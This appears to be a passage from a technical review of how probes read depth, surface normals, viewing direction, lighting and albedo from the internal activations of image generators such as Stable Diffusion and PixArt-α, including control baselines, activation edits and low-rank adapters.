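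To predict depth in a room, the probe divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins and gives each bin a probability. The prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. For surface normals it outputs the three components of the direction and a fourth number for its uncertainty. These are the results on NYU Depth v2:

| Network | Depth error (RMSE) | Depth within a factor of 1.25 | Normal error (RMSE) | Normals within 11.25° |
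|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.33 m | 93% | 22.4° | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.48 m | 83% | 24.7° | 58% |
| MiDaS | 0.53 m | 79% | 28.5° | 50% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.94 m | 52% | 34.7° | 30% |

OpenCLIP reached an AUC of 99.2 for depth order in the test of Zhan and colleagues, but its depth maps were poor in the study by El Banani and colleagues. This is probably because deciding which of two regions is clearly farther away is much easier than estimating the distance of every pixel. The two studies also used OpenCLIP networks of different sizes, but this is a less likely explanation because El Banani and colleagues found that larger networks generally helped only a little. Training on captions can't be the only reason for the poor maps either, since a convolutional version of OpenCLIP had a depth error of 0.48 metres, the same as Stable Diffusion.

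MiDaS is a depth estimator, yet a probe on its internal features predicts depth less accurately than a probe on Stable Diffusion's. One possible reason is that MiDaS learned relative inverse depth, which has no fixed scale, whereas this test measures depth in metres. The score therefore reflects how well the frozen features suit the probe and the chosen units, as well as how much the network has learned about depth.

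Stable Diffusion may also be capable of an error below 0.48 metres. El Banani and colleagues found that low noise worked best with their probe, but in *CleanDIFT* a linear depth probe on the same version of Stable Diffusion did best at t = 299.

On photographs of single objects, Stable Diffusion got 40% of the normals within 11.25° and DINOv2 got 48%. The objects appear in many poses, so coarse rules such as "the floor points up" help little.

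In a more practical test, Zhan and colleagues took the features that had worked best for perpendicular planes, added them to iDisc, an existing estimator of surface normals, and trained it briefly. The mean angular error fell from 14.6° to 13.8°, but the share of normals within 11.25° of the true direction also fell, from 64% to 58%. The features seem to have prevented some large errors but reduced precision.

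### What each kind of probe can show

The objection from El Banani and colleagues mainly affects how to interpret a linear probe that fails. The score of 99.6 for depth order is still good evidence that Stable Diffusion encodes which region is farther away, but the score of 83.6 for material is only weak evidence that the model lacks information about material.

Although a larger probe makes a failure more informative, it also makes a success harder to attribute to the network's features, because the probe may compute part of the answer. The poor result for OpenCLIP eases this concern somewhat, since a probe of the same design, trained in the same way, did not produce good depth maps from its features. A network with random weights would be a stricter control, but El Banani and colleagues don't report one. Their results are most useful for ranking networks, and don't provide the direction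 in activation space that Chen and colleagues' interventions require to edit depth.

El Banani and colleagues also object to the yes-or-no questions because a classifier can often answer them by recognising the objects. A cupboard usually stands against a wall and a chair in front of it, so identifying the two gives a good guess about which is closer. Recognising objects can also help in predicting a dense map, but to a lesser extent.

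One of their tests needs no probe. They take two photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints, match the positions with the most similar activations, and check whether the matched positions show the same point in space. With the second decoder block of Stable Diffusion (D3), 66% of the matches in indoor scenes were correct when the viewpoint changed by less than 15°, but only 8% when it changed by more than 60°. For objects, the share fell from 91% for changes below 30° to 11% for changes of 90° to 120°. DINOv2's share for objects also started at 91% but fell only to 32%.

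When two images show a chair from very different angles, Stable Diffusion's features match a leg in one image with a different leg in the other, often the one in the same part of the picture. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks they tested are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". So Stable Diffusion can encode how far away each visible surface is without representing the whole object in a way that stays the same when the camera moves.

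### Perspective and shadow errors in generated images

Good depth readings do not guarantee a picture with correct geometry. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) examined finished pictures rather than activations. In a correct perspective image, the edges of parallel shelves or windows meet at a common vanishing point, and all shadows are consistent with the same light sources.

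Sarkar and colleagues started with 400,000 photographs of rooms and 125,000 of streets and landscapes, captioned them automatically, and used the open image generator Kandinsky 3 to make a counterpart from each caption. A detector can usually recognise generated pictures by traces in the pixels that have nothing to do with geometry. To exclude these cues, they first trained an ordinary image classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones, then kept only the test pictures on which it was wrong or did no better than chance.

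They trained three further classifiers that never see the pixels. One receives only the outlines of objects and their shadows. Another receives the line segments in the picture, and the last a "perspective field", which describes how each pixel is oriented towards the horizon and the vanishing points. Across all the test sets these classifiers had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97. The results on pictures where the pixel classifier was at chance are the most telling:

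| Test pictures | Pixel classifier | Best geometric classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.51 | 0.82 (line segments) |
| Outdoor | 0.51 | 0.84 (perspective field) |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.80 (perspective field and shadows, equally) |

These figures show that the geometry of generated pictures differs from that of photographs, but not that it is wrong. Generated rooms might simply contain fewer lines or more symmetrical views. Sarkar and colleagues respond with heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifiers, which highlight crooked window grilles and chairs with shadows from different lights. These examples are convincing, but they don't measure how common such errors are.

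The transfer to other generators is also mixed. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky pictures detected those of SDXL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not those of DeepFloyd IF. Better geometry in DeepFloyd's pictures doesn't fully explain this, because a classifier trained on them detected them reliably. That classifier did poorly on other generators. At least part of what the classifiers learned must be specific to certain generators.

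Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025) give more direct evidence in *ControlVP*. They drew lines along the edges of buildings in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, and found edges that should be parallel in space but converge at different points in the picture. They show selected cases and do not measure how common the error is.

These findings are consistent with the probe results. If a roof edge runs across a 512-pixel picture at an angle that is 1° off, it ends about 9 pixels from where it should. Each position on the 16×16 grid is 32 pixels wide, so the depth map could be right at every position while the edge misses its vanishing point. Similarly, a model can represent which shadow belongs to which object and still draw the shadow at the wrong angle. Stable Diffusion's activations could be used to match objects with their shadows at an AUC of 95.4, but Sarkar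 and colleagues found errors in the direction and length of shadows in pictures from its successor, SDXL.

### Newer tests on video and lighting

Video makes the geometry easier to check, because a rigid scene has to look consistent as the camera moves. In *Grab-3D*, Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers (2025) tracked vanishing points through 2,284 real and 3,322 generated clips of scenes without moving objects. The vanishing points moved smoothly in the real clips and jittered in the generated ones. A detector based on them beat earlier detectors by 11.8 points of average precision on a test set that included clips from the commercial generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Runway Gen-4. Some of the jitter may come from low frame rates, which let the camera move further between frames. Clips from two of the six generators, CogVideoX and Stable Video Diffusion, have only 8 frames per second, against 16 or 30 in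 the real clips. The method also assumes that each generated clip has the same camera lens as its real counterpart.

Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, measured a violation of projective geometry directly. If only the camera moves, a point x in one frame has to lie on a particular line in another frame. For the matching point x′ this means

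x′ᵀ F x = 0

where F is a 3×3 matrix that depends only on the two camera positions and lenses. They estimated F from matched points in the video itself, so they did not need to know the camera. They then generated several videos for each prompt with Wan 2.1, and fine-tuned a low-rank adapter to prefer the ones that violated the rule least. This reduced the error by 31% and raised the share of videos that people rated as consistent from 54% to 72%.

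Sarkar and colleagues had speculated that better geometry would require a new kind of generator, not just more data. Kupyn and colleagues' result partly counts against this, because a small correction to an existing network removed almost a third of the error, though most of it remained.

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 16 image models match the lighting in a photograph. They took photographs of rooms that contained a grey ball, covered the ball with a flat disc, and asked each model to paint a matte grey ball in its place. They then compared the light direction implied by the painted ball's shading with the correct direction, given by the real ball. The median error ranged from 11.4° for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8° for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

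Newer models were not clearly better. FLUX.1 Fill, from November 2024, beat every later model in the test, including FLUX.2 and Nano Banana 2. Stable Diffusion 2 improved on version 1, but version 3.5 was much worse than either. The models tend to light the ball from the front. Excluding the three weakest models, the median error was about 12° when the light came from the front and 42° when it came from above and behind.

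Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train models to make pictures that look good, and earlier experiments found that people start to notice inconsistent light only when its direction is off by about 30° to 40°. Most of the models did adjust the light to the position in the room. When each picture contained two balls, the angle between their light directions was typically within 5° of the true angle for 12 of the 16 models, although these figures are medians, so over- and underestimates can cancel out.

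## Whether a probe reads scene geometry or picture cues

A single picture contains no distances, so any depth estimate from it relies on cues. The benchmark *DepthCues* (2024) covers six that people use: height in the picture, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size, and texture that gets finer with distance. A network that combines such cues into one estimate represents depth in a useful sense. But a probe could also get a fairly good depth map from a network that doesn't represent depth in this sense and only encodes how high each patch is in the picture.

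### Height, central objects and the labels

On flat ground, distant points appear higher in a picture than near ones. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, checked how often this holds in two benchmarks that ask which of two objects in a photograph is farther away. The farther object was higher in 81% of the questions in one benchmark and 61% in the other, lower in 11% of each, and almost level with the nearer object in the rest. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, looked at pairs of objects in indoor photographs. The lower object was nearer in 76% of pairs whose heights in the picture clearly differed. Size was a weaker cue, since the larger object was nearer in only 58%.

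The rule "lower means nearer" therefore fails for about a quarter of such pairs. Zhan and colleagues' score of 99.6 for depth order in Stable Diffusion is too high to come from this rule alone, although they compared regions rather than whole objects. The rule is a bigger concern for full depth maps, where large areas of floor and back wall follow it closely. Salience probes have a similar problem, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

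The labels can also favour simple cues. For an object standing on flat ground, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give the formula

distance = f · Y / y

where f is the focal length in pixels, Y the height of the camera above the ground, and y how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the picture. If the camera is 1.5 metres up and f is 700 pixels, a car that touches the road 70 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away, and one at 35 pixels is 30 metres away.

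Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into road photographs to see which cues the depth network MonoDepth used. The estimated distance changed roughly as it should when they changed only a car's vertical position in the picture, but stayed the same when they changed only its size. MonoDepth was trained on images from a camera fixed to a car, which makes vertical position an unusually reliable cue. MiDaS, which supplied the depth labels for Chen and colleagues, was trained on far more varied pictures and may weigh the cues differently.

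But MiDaS can also get depth wrong. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that suggest depth on a flat surface. All six depth models they show, including MiDaS, predicted relief that was not there, either on the illusion itself or when a crop removed its surroundings. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that illusions consistently mislead existing methods for estimating depth from one picture.

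If Stable Diffusion generates a street with a pit painted on the road, MiDaS may label the pit as a real hole. A probe that correctly reads the road as flat would then score lower. Photographs with measured depth avoid this problem, but a probe could still predict their depth from height in the image, since the floor at the bottom of a photograph is nearer to the camera.

### Control tasks and a position-only baseline

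*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can achieve by memorizing, using probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

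| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have memorized much of its answer. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

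For pictures, a control task can use grid position in place of the word. It would give each position a random depth and use the same random map for every picture. This is a poor test of whether a probe relies on height in the picture, because a linear probe at a 64×64 layer has 320 weights and cannot memorize 4,096 random values, but it can encode "lower means nearer" with a single direction. A probe could therefore fail the control task and still get most of its depth map from height. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly criticizes the original control tasks because random labels may create a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language.

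*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that would suit depth better. At each position in a language model's chain of reasoning, it shuffles the real labels among examples. Doing the same with depth maps would mean swapping the depths at each image position between pictures, so each position would keep its usual range of depths but the depths would come from the wrong pictures. A probe that reads only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

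An even simpler baseline uses only position. It predicts the average of the training depth maps for every test picture. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) used this mean depth map as a reference for its depth network. Here is a small example with three rows and two columns. Values are relative inverse depth, so higher values are nearer. In the training pictures, both columns are the same.

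| Row | Training picture 1 | Training picture 2 | Average | Test picture, left | Test picture, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bottom | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The test picture has a near object in the middle row on the right. Predicting the overall average of 0.5 everywhere gives an RMSE of 0.32. The average map is wrong only at the object, where it predicts 0.4 instead of 0.8, so its RMSE is √(0.16 / 6) = 0.16. A probe with an RMSE of 0.15 would have 78% less squared error than the constant guess but only 16% less than the average map, so it has hardly detected the object.

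Chen and colleagues report no such baseline for depth, so it is unclear how much position could contribute to the improvement from 0.95 on the random network to 0.47 on the trained one. In *From Edges to Depth*, linear probes on a vision transformer with random weights had an average error of about 1.07 metres on indoor photographs, compared with 0.875 metres after training. The random network still did better than a constant guess, which the paper attributes to the position codes that this architecture adds to every patch.

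### Position signals and abnormal spots in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives no position codes, but it develops a position signal anyway. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, ran the U-Net on 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes with a little added noise (t = 50). They fitted a linear probe to predict the row and column that each activation came from. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs in the layers from Encoder 3 through the bottleneck to Decoder 2. These layers have coarser grids, which make the task easier, but the probe still did better on them when Loos and Linhardt scored the finer layers on an equally coarse grid.

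Decoder 2 is also where Chen and colleagues found their lowest depth errors. If an activation is roughly the sum of a position part p and a content part c, a depth probe computes

w·a = w·p + w·c

and training will use both terms if both help. This doesn't show that the depth probes relied heavily on position, only that they could have.

The random-weight control cannot rule out that the probe uses position. If the U-Net acquires its position signal in training, as Loos and Linhardt believe, a random copy has little or none of it. Any help that the trained network's probe gets from position then adds to the gap between the two networks. The position signal also complicates the depth edits, because pushing an activation towards "near" may also push it towards "bottom of the picture".

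Loos and Linhardt found two other oddities unrelated to scene content. Activations in the corners are unusually similar, even across different pictures. About a quarter of the photographs also contain at least one small spot, usually 2×2 positions, where the activation vectors are abnormally long. On a 16×16 grid, such a spot covers 64×64 pixels.

A linear probe's output, w·a, doubles if the activation vector a doubles in length and keeps its direction, which can create a false bump or hole in the depth map. The spots stay in the same place from layer to layer, so comparing layers will not expose them. They move when the noise timestep changes, so combining several timesteps might dilute them. Loos and Linhardt warn that the spots could harm depth estimation but did not measure the effect.

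### Viewing direction with the objects held in place

Some studies control for position by building scenes in which it doesn't indicate depth. Min and colleagues rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, so that height in the picture no longer indicated distance. Zou and Marttinen fitted linear probes on rendered scenes in which the nearer object was higher as often as lower, and larger as often as smaller.

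Their probes used the difference between two objects' activations in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and were right on more than 97% of rendered scenes. Probes fitted on photographs with the same balance of cues were right on 83% of photographs where height pointed to the wrong object. Accuracy on these cases fell to 40% when a grey image replaced the photograph, so the answers did depend on the picture. Depth probes can therefore use much more than height, at least in this kind of model, which answers questions about pictures rather than generating them.

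The most careful test for image generators concerns camera direction instead of depth. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, from November 2026, Peize Ding rendered a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor and moved the camera around them. For every camera position, the renderer adjusted the aim and focal length to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. Only their apparent size, the perspective, the shading and the shadows changed.

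The probe predicts α, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the pair of spheres. Ding averaged the activations in a small square on each sphere and fitted a linear readout for cos α and sin α. Predicting α directly would treat 359° and 1° as far apart, although the two views are almost the same. A readout of (0.5, 0.87), for example, corresponds to an angle of 60°. Random guessing gives an average error of 90°.

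The main comparison is with a small nonlinear decoder that uses none of the models' activations. Its inputs are measurements from the picture: the areas and positions of the spheres' outlines, and the sizes, positions and shapes of their shadows. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the activations encode anything beyond these measurements.

Ding fitted all the decoders on circular camera paths through the two spheres, then tested them in new scenes on elliptical paths. Some parts of the ellipses lie close to the training cameras. In other parts, the distance to the nearest training camera is at least half the distance between the spheres, so the decoder has to extrapolate. Ding repeated the test with scanned household objects in realistic light. The eight frozen models include MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and CLIP and SigLIP,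 which learned to match pictures with captions. PixArt-α and DiT-XL/2 are diffusion transformers. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| Source of the prediction | Spheres, inside the range | Spheres, outside | Scanned objects, inside | Scanned objects, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 11.9 | 21.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 47.5 |
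| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 24.5 | 56.1 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 46.5 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | – | – |
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 | 22.7 | 94.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 107.7 |
| Measured shapes and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

For spheres inside the range, the measurement decoder is as accurate as the probes on any of the models, so an ordinary probing study could not have told them apart. Outside the range, the measurement decoder's error rises to 63°, while the error for seven of the eight models stays between about 6° and 8°. Stable Diffusion 3 has an error of 22°. The same kind of probe on each model's input, before its first block, is off by 11° to 40° even inside the range, so the models compute something that makes the direction easier to read.

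The measurement decoder may have failed partly because nonlinear networks often extrapolate badly, although a linear decoder of the measured outlines did even worse, with an error of 102°. A more serious limitation is that the models can use shading and the floor pattern, but the decoders receive no measurements of either. When Ding gave each scene a different floor, PixArt-α's error outside the range rose to 40° and DINOv2's to 17°. Moving the light between scenes made little difference.

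Replacing the spheres with cylinders raised the errors outside the range to 68° for PixArt-α and 55° for DINOv2. The visible top of a cylinder changes with both the camera's direction and height, and the views outside the range combined directions and heights that the training views lacked. The readouts had evidently learned to use this cue. Ding accepts that cues which change with direction in the same way in every scene could also explain the sphere results. The models' activations thus contain more information than the measured outlines and shadows, but that information need not be an abstract angle.

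The results for scanned objects are much weaker. PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 do no better than guessing outside the range, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 does best, with an error of 14°. The reason is unclear, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 differs from the two transformers in training data and size as well as architecture. The measurement decoder is already off by 49° inside the range, so it isn't a useful comparison here, as it was in the sphere test. For PixArt-α and DINOv2, Ding also fitted a separate readout for each pair of objects. These readouts were accurate to about 3° inside the range but off by at least 70° outside it.

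### Removing a direction from the activations

The depth edits in Stable Diffusion lacked the random-direction control of *From Edges to Depth*. To remove a direction from a vision transformer's activations, that paper computes

h′ = h − (h·ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, or a random direction for comparison. At layer 8, the average error for depth rose from 0.88 to 1.60 metres after removing the probe's direction, and stayed at about 0.87 metres after removing a random one. The paper puts the effect of random directions below 1%, but its own table has an increase of 9% at the input layer.

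This control is well designed because it uses the same operation, removes the same number of dimensions and includes several random draws. The outcome measure is weaker, because the original probe's error has to rise whether or not the network uses the direction. Since h′ has no component along ŵ, w·h′ is zero and the probe predicts the same constant for every patch. The paper acknowledges this circularity and notes that a fully causal claim would require measuring the effect on the network's classifications.

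A less circular experiment in the same paper replaces the depth component at one layer with that of another picture, then reads depth with the probes of later layers. After a replacement at layer 8, 76% of the change remained one layer later, compared with 12% after a replacement at layer 1.

Ding also measured the effect in later layers. The edits concern a plane, because a direction around a circle needs two coordinates. To find it, Ding fitted

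h̃ ≈ W · (cos α, sin α)

where h̃ is the activation minus its average along a camera path, and the two columns of W are the same for all scenes. In PixArt-α, the plane is clearest at block 6. There it explains 71% of the variation in the difference between the two spheres' activations in new scenes. Ding edited the activations on the spheres at this block and decoded α from later ones, using decoders fitted on unedited activations.

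| Edit at block 6 of PixArt-α | Share of variance in the edited directions | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7° | 7.1° |
| Remove the direction plane | 31% | 36.6° | 13.1° |
| Remove a random plane | 0.2% | 7.0° | 7.0° |
| Remove six other directions | 34% | 8.8° | 8.2° |
| Turn the direction plane by 180° | – | 95.2° | 28.8° |
| Make an equally large shift in a random plane | – | 27.1° | 11.0° |

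The random plane alone would be a weak control, since it contains only 0.2% of the variance and removing it changes almost nothing. The six other directions are a much stronger control because they contain slightly more variance than the direction plane, and removing them changed the model's noise prediction almost four times as much as removing that plane did. α still remained readable without them, so later blocks get much of their information about viewing direction from the direction plane.

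The 180° turn is harder to interpret. An equally large shift in a random plane raised the error to 27°, so some of the error from the turn is due to the size of the shift. The turn also did not establish the opposite direction. At block 7, the decoded angles were about 90° from both the old and new directions, and in later blocks they drifted back towards the old one.

### Why the generated view did not turn

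Ding tested whether the plane can control the generated picture. Ding first ran a deterministic sampler backwards on 16 renders to find the noisy latents from which PixArt-α would regenerate them, which worked well for 8. Ding then generated these 8 again and, at every denoising step, forced the plane in blocks 2 to 12 to a direction 90° or 180° away from the original. The view moved by at most 7°, although the edits altered the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture.

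Guiding the latent with a gradient failed as well. Guidance could bring the readout to within 10° of its target, but the spheres mostly just changed colour. This resembles the probe hacking that Wang and colleagues described. Ding attributes the failure to where the gradient acts. The readout uses only activations on the spheres, which cover 5% of the latent but receive 42% of the gradient. The floor and background cover about 90% and receive 52%, so the gradient is 14 times weaker there per unit of area. Guidance can therefore change the readout more easily by recolouring the spheres than by redrawing the whole scene.

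Chen and colleagues' depth edits, by contrast, did change the layout. They set a separate target at each grid position, and each target concerned only the surface at that position. Viewing direction is a property of the whole scene, but Ding edited it only on the two objects. The picture's perspective depends on the floor, shadows and background, whose activations Ding did not edit directly.

Timing is a less likely explanation because Ding's edits began at t = 800, where PixArt-α's input is noisier than at the first step in Chen and colleagues' runs. At t = 800, the input contains about 4% as much clean latent as noise.

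The depth edits may have worked through the probe's direction or merely through the object's outline in the shifted map. An edit to the viewing direction, which provides no outline of the new view, failed. This is consistent with the outline causing much of the depth edits' effect, but the two studies used different models and tested different properties, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

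Editing the activations of only two objects can work when the output depends mainly on those objects. Zou and Marttinen asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of two objects was closer, and strengthened the model's own depth reading by pushing the two objects' activations in opposite directions along the probe's axis. On rendered scenes where height was misleading, accuracy rose from 43% to 71%, while pushing along random directions left it at about 42%. Accuracy on photographs rose less, from 75% to 81%, and the same method made the two Gemma 4 models less accurate on photographs.

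## Recovering normals, depth, albedo and shading with low-rank adapters

A linear probe uses a separate formula to read a scene property out of a generator, but one can also make the generator output the property itself. Maps of depth, surface normals, albedo and shading need at most three colour channels, so they fit the format of the pictures that image generators already output. In 2023, Du and colleagues produced such maps by making small corrections to the weights of Stable Diffusion. Their method, which they revised in 2024, is known as Intrinsic LoRA. It followed an experiment on an older kind of generator, which needed no changes to its weights.

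### A fixed offset in StyleGAN

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, worked with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Such a generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. StyleGAN turns random numbers into a code w, and then turns w into a finished picture G(w) in one pass. Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset d for each property, such that

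G(w + d) = the property map of the scene in G(w)

The same d has to work for every w. To find it, they generated about 2,000 pictures, labelled them with existing predictors, and adjusted d until G(w + d) matched the labels as closely as possible. The search took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, and about 200 pictures were often enough.

The resulting depth maps differed from those of ZoeDepth, a depth estimator, by 0.102 on average, while four other estimators differed from ZoeDepth by 0.124 to 0.139. But StyleGAN had an advantage over the other estimators because the search had fitted the offset to ZoeDepth's maps. StyleGAN had the same advantage for surface normals but still did worse, with a difference of 0.083 compared with about 0.050 for the others.

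Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, so nothing in the search required the two maps to multiply to give the picture. In their examples, the product of these maps was still closer to the picture than the product of the maps from the method that had supplied the labels. Reproducing the picture is necessary for a correct split but not sufficient, because an albedo map identical to the picture, with a shading of 1 everywhere, would also reproduce it perfectly.

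A control search for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture found none, so an offset cannot produce every transformation. The control is rather easy to pass, though, because a swap has to move everything across the picture, while property maps leave every object in place. A closer control would keep the outlines and fill them with values unrelated to the scene.

They also changed the lighting of 214 generated scenes in 16 ways, using further offsets. A scene's normals should not depend on its lighting, but the existing predictors' normals changed by 8° on average. StyleGAN's changed much less. This comparison is not quite fair to the predictors, because they estimated normals from the relit picture, whereas StyleGAN computed them from the code.

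The method does not work on photographs because it needs the code w that reproduces the photograph, and Bhattad and colleagues found that the offsets are unreliable for codes recovered by existing methods. It also could not be applied directly to diffusion models, because nobody had found a similar code in them. Du and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, learning a new "word" for surface normals to put in the prompt while keeping Stable Diffusion's weights fixed. This failed completely, so they changed the weights.

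### The low-rank correction

The change is small. If W is a weight matrix in an attention layer and a is the activation it multiplies, the adapted layer computes

o = W·a + U·(L·a)

Training adjusts only U and L and leaves W fixed. L is a wide matrix with r rows, and U is a tall matrix with r columns. Du and colleagues set r, the rank of the adapter, to 8.

Each row of L works like a linear probe. The adapter multiplies the probe's result by the matching column of U and adds the product to the layer's output. For example, if r = 1, the activation (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the row (1, 0.5, −0.4) give 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the column of U is (0, 2, 1), the adapter adds (0, 1.8, 0.9) to the output. A rank-8 adapter can thus compute eight weighted sums at each position and use each one to scale a direction that it adds to the output.

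A 1,280×1,280 matrix W has 1,638,400 numbers. L and U each have 8 × 1,280 = 10,240, so the adapter adds 20,480, or 1.25% of the original. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 self-attention and 16 cross-attention layers, each with four matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. Adapters on all of these matrices add 1.59 million numbers, or 0.17% of the 943 million in the U-Net and autoencoder together.

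At the start of training, U contains only zeros, so the adapted network behaves exactly like the original. L has to start with nonzero values, because the gradient for U depends on L·a and the gradient for L depends on U. If both were zero, neither would change. Each property gets its own adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original image generator.

### One pass on a finished picture

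For Stable Diffusion, the most accurate version runs the U-Net once:

1. The autoencoder compresses the photograph into its latent, to which the method adds no noise.
2. The adapted U-Net receives this latent, a timestep and a prompt that names the property, such as "surface normal" or "albedo".
3. The output of the U-Net, which would normally be an estimate of the noise, counts as the latent of the map.
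4. The autoencoder's decoder turns that latent into the map, just as it would turn it into a picture.

Du and colleagues set the timestep to full noise, t = 999, although the input is a clean picture. They got equivalent results with the timestep for no noise. In Zhan and colleagues' work, t indicated how much noise the photograph contained. In Du and colleagues' experiment, it is only a fixed number that the adapter learns to work with. Because the input is clean at either setting, the experiment does not show when scene information appears during generation.

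During training, the autoencoder also compresses the label, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the U-Net's output and the compressed label. For surface normals, the angle between the predicted and correct directions would be a better measure of error, but the angle between two latent vectors has no clear physical meaning, so training does not penalize angular error directly.

Du and colleagues took their labels from existing methods. Omnidata supplied the normals and ZoeDepth the depth maps. For albedo and shading, they used Paradigms, a self-supervised method that splits a picture into the two. They trained on 4,000 photographs from DIODE, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with measured geometry, although a few hundred were enough to give recognisable normals. Training for normals or depth took about 15,000 updates on four photographs each, or about 15 passes through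 the full set. Albedo and shading needed roughly half as many updates.

### Accuracy on photographs

DIODE provides measurements of real scenes, so the adapter can be scored against those rather than against its own label source. In the table, "label source" means Omnidata for normals and ZoeDepth for depth. DINOv2, the recognition network that did about as well as Stable Diffusion in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, also received rank-8 adapters, plus a linear layer to turn its features into a map.

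| Method | Normals, mean error | Normals, median error | Depth, RMS error | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label source | 18.90° | 13.36° | 0.2693 | 47.6% |
| DINOv2 with adapters | 19.74° | 13.72° | 0.2094 | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, one pass | 20.31° | 12.54° | 0.2046 | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, many steps | 23.74° | 19.08° | 0.2651 | 43.2% |

The one-pass adapter comes close to the methods that supplied its training labels and beats them on two of the four measures. For normals, its typical error is smaller than Omnidata's, but its average error is larger, so it must make more large mistakes. For depth, its RMS error is lower than ZoeDepth's because its large errors are smaller or rarer, but fewer of its values are within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. Less than half of ZoeDepth's own values are that close, so none of these depth maps is very accurate in absolute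 terms. An earlier version of the paper gives all the depth errors as ten times smaller, so they are more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating distances.

Du and colleagues suggest that an adapter can beat the labels it learned from because Stable Diffusion's implicit knowledge of the scene may be more accurate than the supervised predictor's. The DINOv2 result makes this less convincing for depth. DINOv2 cannot generate pictures, yet with the same labels it also beat ZoeDepth on RMS error, by almost as much. A simpler explanation for both networks would be that label errors that vary from picture to picture partly cancel out over 4,000 photographs, and that the training and test photographs come from the same collection.

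### Why more denoising steps did not help

Du and colleagues tried to get sharper maps by generating them over many steps, as the model normally does with pictures. The maps became sharper but no longer lined up with the photograph, and their colours were off.

The way sampling works explains the misalignment. In a single pass, the network's input is the complete photograph. In a multi-step run, the network starts from noise or a noisy latent and then refines its own unfinished map. Where noise has hidden the photograph, the network has to fill in plausible content, such as a door frame that may not be exactly where the real one is. Adding less noise doesn't solve the problem. Du and colleagues tried the editing method SDEdit, which adds a chosen amount of noise to the photograph and denoises from there, and got severe artifacts. They attribute these to the large difference between the colours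 of a photograph and those of a normal map.

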